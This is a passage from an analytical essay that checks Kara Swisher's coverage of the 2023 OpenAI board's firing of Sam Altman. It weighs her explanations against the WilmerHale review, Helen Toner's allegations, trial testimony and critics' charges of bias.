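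Swisher's clearest mistake was expecting Microsoft to get board seats. She cited its 49 percent stake and Nadella's remark to her that he would not be surprised again. But the stake was in the for-profit arm and gave Microsoft no right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, and Nadella had avoided the question when she asked him directly about a seat. He wanted warning of major decisions, which an observer without a vote could provide. Bass (2023), in *Microsoft wants governance overhaul at OpenAI*, reported that Microsoft wanted to avoid another surprise and was still discussing which changes to request.

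## Why the board fired Altman, and what Swisher said about it

Readers could check most of Swisher's posts about the talks within a day. Her explanation of the firing took far longer to check because the directors said little in public. She kept changing that explanation until the following March.

### From "misalignment" to "power struggle"

Swisher's first-night posts contained two possible explanations for the firing. One was a "misalignment" between OpenAI's profit and nonprofit sides, which she thought had come to a head at the developer conference. The other was that the directors found Altman "manipulative and headstrong." Her later accounts built on the first explanation.

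Swisher was soon criticizing the board and arguing for one outcome of a dispute she was also covering. "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery," she wrote in a post quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. On CNN she called the directors "incompetent" and argued that they should resign so that Altman could return, according to Disconnect.

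Days later, with Altman back in his job, Swisher told Chris Wallace on CNN that it was "a false dichotomy" to set people who wanted to go faster against people who wanted more safeguards. Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?* quotes her reason, that Altman talked about the problems more than a lot of tech people did. This reason is weak, because a chief executive can talk about the dangers of AI and still move faster than his directors would like. Her claim also fits badly with her first posts, because "too far, too fast" is a complaint about speed, even if the division between profit and nonprofit is not quite the same as the one between speed and safety.

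Swisher described the two camps again in *Burn Book*, published in February 2024. According to Disconnect's summary, she wrote that OpenAI had split between optimists like Altman and "doomers" like Sutskever, who believed that artificial general intelligence was near and threatened humanity, and that the company was doing too little about it. In her account, the doomers saw their chance and removed Altman, but misjudged their own strength.

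On 7 March 2024, in a conversation recorded by City Arts & Lectures, Swisher told Altman the crisis had been "just a power struggle." She said the board had become too small and lost its balance, and the people left in control had a particular point of view and "decided to take power." She still thought the disagreement over the speed of AI was real, but she was irritated that people had turned it into a great struggle of civilization when OpenAI was "just a company."

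In none of these versions did the firing depend on whether Altman had told the directors the truth.

### The first denials

Early on Saturday 18 November Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo about the firing, which The Information reported by 10:58 am. He attributed the firing to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board," according to the text in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and wrote that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. On Sunday night Shear, the new interim chief executive, posted that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that," but he did not say what the reasoning was.

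Neither Lightcap nor Shear had taken part in the decision. Lightcap was also pressing for Altman's return that weekend, and Shear had only just got the job. Under Shear's wording, the directors could still have been uneasy about safety in general without having a specific disagreement. Sutskever did take part, and some employees took his defense of the firing to mean that the company was moving too fast. Swisher's first explanation was therefore a reasonable reading of what insiders were hearing.

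Better evidence about Altman's conduct came out just after he returned. *The Washington Post* reported, in a passage that Disconnect quotes, that the board had worried about "a pattern of consistent and subtle manipulation" and thought Altman was trying to remove checks on his power. A second *Post* report a couple of weeks later added allegations that he had been "psychologically abusive" and had set employees against each other. Swisher had used a similar word, "manipulative", in her first-night post.

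Toner then spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported her as saying that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. On X, Toner wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work." She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her duties if she did not resign at once, since the firing might bring the company down. Toner thought that even the company's destruction could "align with the mission." That view would astonish an investor, and it makes Swisher's talk of a misalignment easier to understand, whatever the immediate reason for the firing.

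### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI released its summary of the WilmerHale review the day after Swisher's evening with Altman (Fortune, 2024). The lawyers attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board. According to the summary, they found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

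WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November, which called Altman "not consistently candid," had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. That finding counts against the view that the phrase was a cover for factional politics.

The most quoted finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." But the lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion." Together, these findings mean the board could either fire Altman or keep him. They do not clear him, although OpenAI opened its announcement by expressing the new board's "full confidence" in him and Brockman.

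OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review does not settle whether Altman lied. The law firm examined management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others it found itself. The summary lists none of these problems, so outsiders cannot tell which complaints the lawyers believed, or whether they thought any particular statement by Altman was false.

The lawyers were plainer about how the directors had carried out the firing, which they said was done on an "abridged timeframe," without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers found that the directors had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI. These findings support the substance of Swisher's complaints about the board, though not the language she used.

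### The allegations and Altman's answers

Toner gave a fuller account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her accusing Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board." She said he always had an innocuous explanation, and that it took the four directors years to conclude they could not believe him. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment.

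One of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about on Twitter. This was an omission rather than a false statement, but it still mattered for a nonprofit board, particularly if, as *The Atlantic* reported, OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly out of fear that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot.

In Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, it came as a surprise to the directors that the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million, belonged to Altman himself. Its profits would therefore not go to OpenAI's investors. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Marcus recounts that Altman later gave up both his stake and his control, after Dan Primack of Axios had drawn attention to the arrangement. Even if Altman made nothing from the fund, the directors still had grounds for complaint, because they had not known who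 owned it.

The most serious allegations concern safety checks. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner said on the podcast, in a passage Marcus transcribed, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes "on multiple occasions."

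Hagey's account and Toner's interview may well come from the same person, but Murati's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial concerned a separate incident. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré reported that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no." Murati had her own grievances against Altman, but she was testifying under oath about something he had told her himself.

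As her last example, Toner said that after her October 2023 paper appeared, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Sutskever also objected to the paper, which complicates her account a little. Toner said the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman, so the episode strengthened their existing case.

Quartz (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial whether he was "completely trustworthy," and that Altman first said "I believe so" and then yes. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him almost no justification beyond claiming he had been less than forthcoming.

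Farrow and Marantz discussed Sutskever's memos in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Marantz said there was "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of smaller episodes. Some were trivial, such as Altman's claim to have been a champion ping-pong player, which he says was probably a joke. Others involved what he told directors and executives about safety testing. Altman spoke to the reporters about being a people pleaser and said he had changed. According to Semafor, Dario Amodei, another senior colleague, had also compiled memos. Amodei left OpenAI and now runs a competitor, Anthropic, which he co-founded.

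### Safety or honesty

WilmerHale and Toner both said that safety was not the reason for the firing, but several of the known allegations are about safety processes. Their agreement is weaker evidence because each side had a motive to play safety down. OpenAI did not want customers to think that its directors had feared its products, and Toner did not want people to think she had wrecked a company over an ideology.

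The board most likely objected to the false statements themselves, some of which were about safety. If a chief executive tells a director that a committee approved three features, and the director then learns that it approved one, the director has a reason to distrust the chief executive even if all three features are harmless. WilmerHale's phrase "product safety" would not cover that complaint.

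Safety helps explain why these directors took dishonesty so seriously. The board of an ordinary software company might have tolerated the same behavior for longer. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, McCauley testified about growing doubts over whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." She also said the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Marantz quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not the person who should have "his finger on the button."

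This evidence partly confirms Swisher's report of a misalignment. The directors did doubt that the nonprofit could control the business beneath it, but they acted because of concerns about Altman's honesty. The developer conference is unlikely to have been the trigger. Platformer mentioned reports that the AI agents announced there had infuriated Sutskever, but he had been thinking about removing Altman for about a year, the directors were discussing it by October, and both Toner and WilmerHale denied that speed was the issue. This contradicts that part of her explanation. Her report that the directors found Altman manipulative is confirmed, and it was the most useful thing she posted about their motives.

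Swisher's phrase "power struggle" is harder to test, because almost any fight over a chief executive's job is one. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* also lists power struggles among the causes in Hagey's account, which supports Swisher. But calling the dispute "just" a power struggle leaves out what the directors said Altman had done.

### The charge that she carried Altman's side

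In the Disconnect essay, Paris Marx argues that Swisher cast Altman as the victim of rivals with no legitimate complaint, and that this story helped him return with more power. He calls her a "central conduit" for Altman's version of events. Marcus makes a similar charge. He says Swisher blocked him on X for defending the board, and that she should have disclosed her friendship with Altman and recused herself.

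Swisher's own posts are the strongest evidence for the charge. She knew what the directors thought of Altman's character and told her readers, but at the same time she told them not to take it seriously. She then called on television for the directors to leave. She did not know whether Altman had misled the board, so she had no good basis for dismissing the possibility.

Marx and Marcus go further than that evidence allows. Marx infers that Swisher was a conduit because her commentary fit Altman's interests, but the fit could also come from honest agreement or from sources who had themselves been misled. Marcus paraphrases her view as "Sam was basically innocent" rather than quoting her. He had also quarreled with her and had criticized Altman for some time.

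Swisher has a reasonable defense. She quoted both sides on the first night, and the board made fair coverage difficult by refusing to explain itself, even to its own executives. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to give their reasons or resign, or the executive team would quit. Hagey reports that the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati.

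Sympathy for Altman was also widespread. On the first weekend, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) reported comparisons with Apple's firing of Steve Jobs. Later critics of Altman agree that the board handled the situation badly. Farrow, after more than a year of reporting on him, said that the old board "did not acquit themselves strategically."

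Casey Newton, a journalist and friend of Swisher's, criticized the board that Monday without dismissing its complaint. He wrote in Platformer that the directors had botched their role, but he also listed Altman's other ventures, including a planned chip company, and asked what Altman had told the board about them and when. Newton had no access to the memos either, and he left open the question of Altman's candor, as Swisher could have done.

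### Her defense of her methods

Marcus published his criticism shortly after Toner's podcast interview, and at the time he knew of no public comment by Swisher on what Toner had said. The closest Swisher came to a reply was in March, before either critic wrote, when she told Altman on stage that she had wanted the story to be accurate and had checked the rumors about his private life. Farrow later spent months investigating such rumors and found no evidence for the most persistent one, though Swisher may not have heard that one in 2023.

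Swisher said she knew the personalities involved and what they were likely to be up to, so "I could guess what was happening, and then I would follow it up." This is a normal way for an experienced reporter to find a story, but it is especially risky when she likes one of the people involved, because she starts by assuming he is behaving well. She also rejected neutrality as a goal and quoted the journalist Christiane Amanpour's rule to be "truthful, not neutral."

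Swisher still thought well of Altman that evening. She told him that he did "a pretty good job" of weighing the dangers of AI against its benefits, and that she hoped OpenAI would be the Google of this century and not the Netscape. But she also pressed him about reports that he was raising $7 trillion, told him that he would have to pay for copyrighted material, and warned about a few large companies controlling AI. When he asked which board member had given her the warning about humanity's doom, she told him to move on, saying "You won. Be generous with your win."

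### Briefing by Altman's allies

Altman's side worked hard to win people over that weekend. Newton wrote that Altman had "cleverly coordinated" his posts on X with allies inside the company. Farrow described Altman telling investors that the board had fired him over something "vaporous." Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* that Altman has since credited Chesky and the investor Ron Conway with helping to save OpenAI and stopping him from "making several mistakes."

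None of them names Swisher as someone the allies briefed. She reported on Chesky's part in the talks and spoke warmly of him on stage, but that does not show that he was her source.

McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup." Swisher's source "on the Sam side" used the word "coup" within hours of the firing. The source may have got the word from one of those calls, but employees also used it at that afternoon's staff meeting, and it is an obvious word for the sudden removal of a chief executive.
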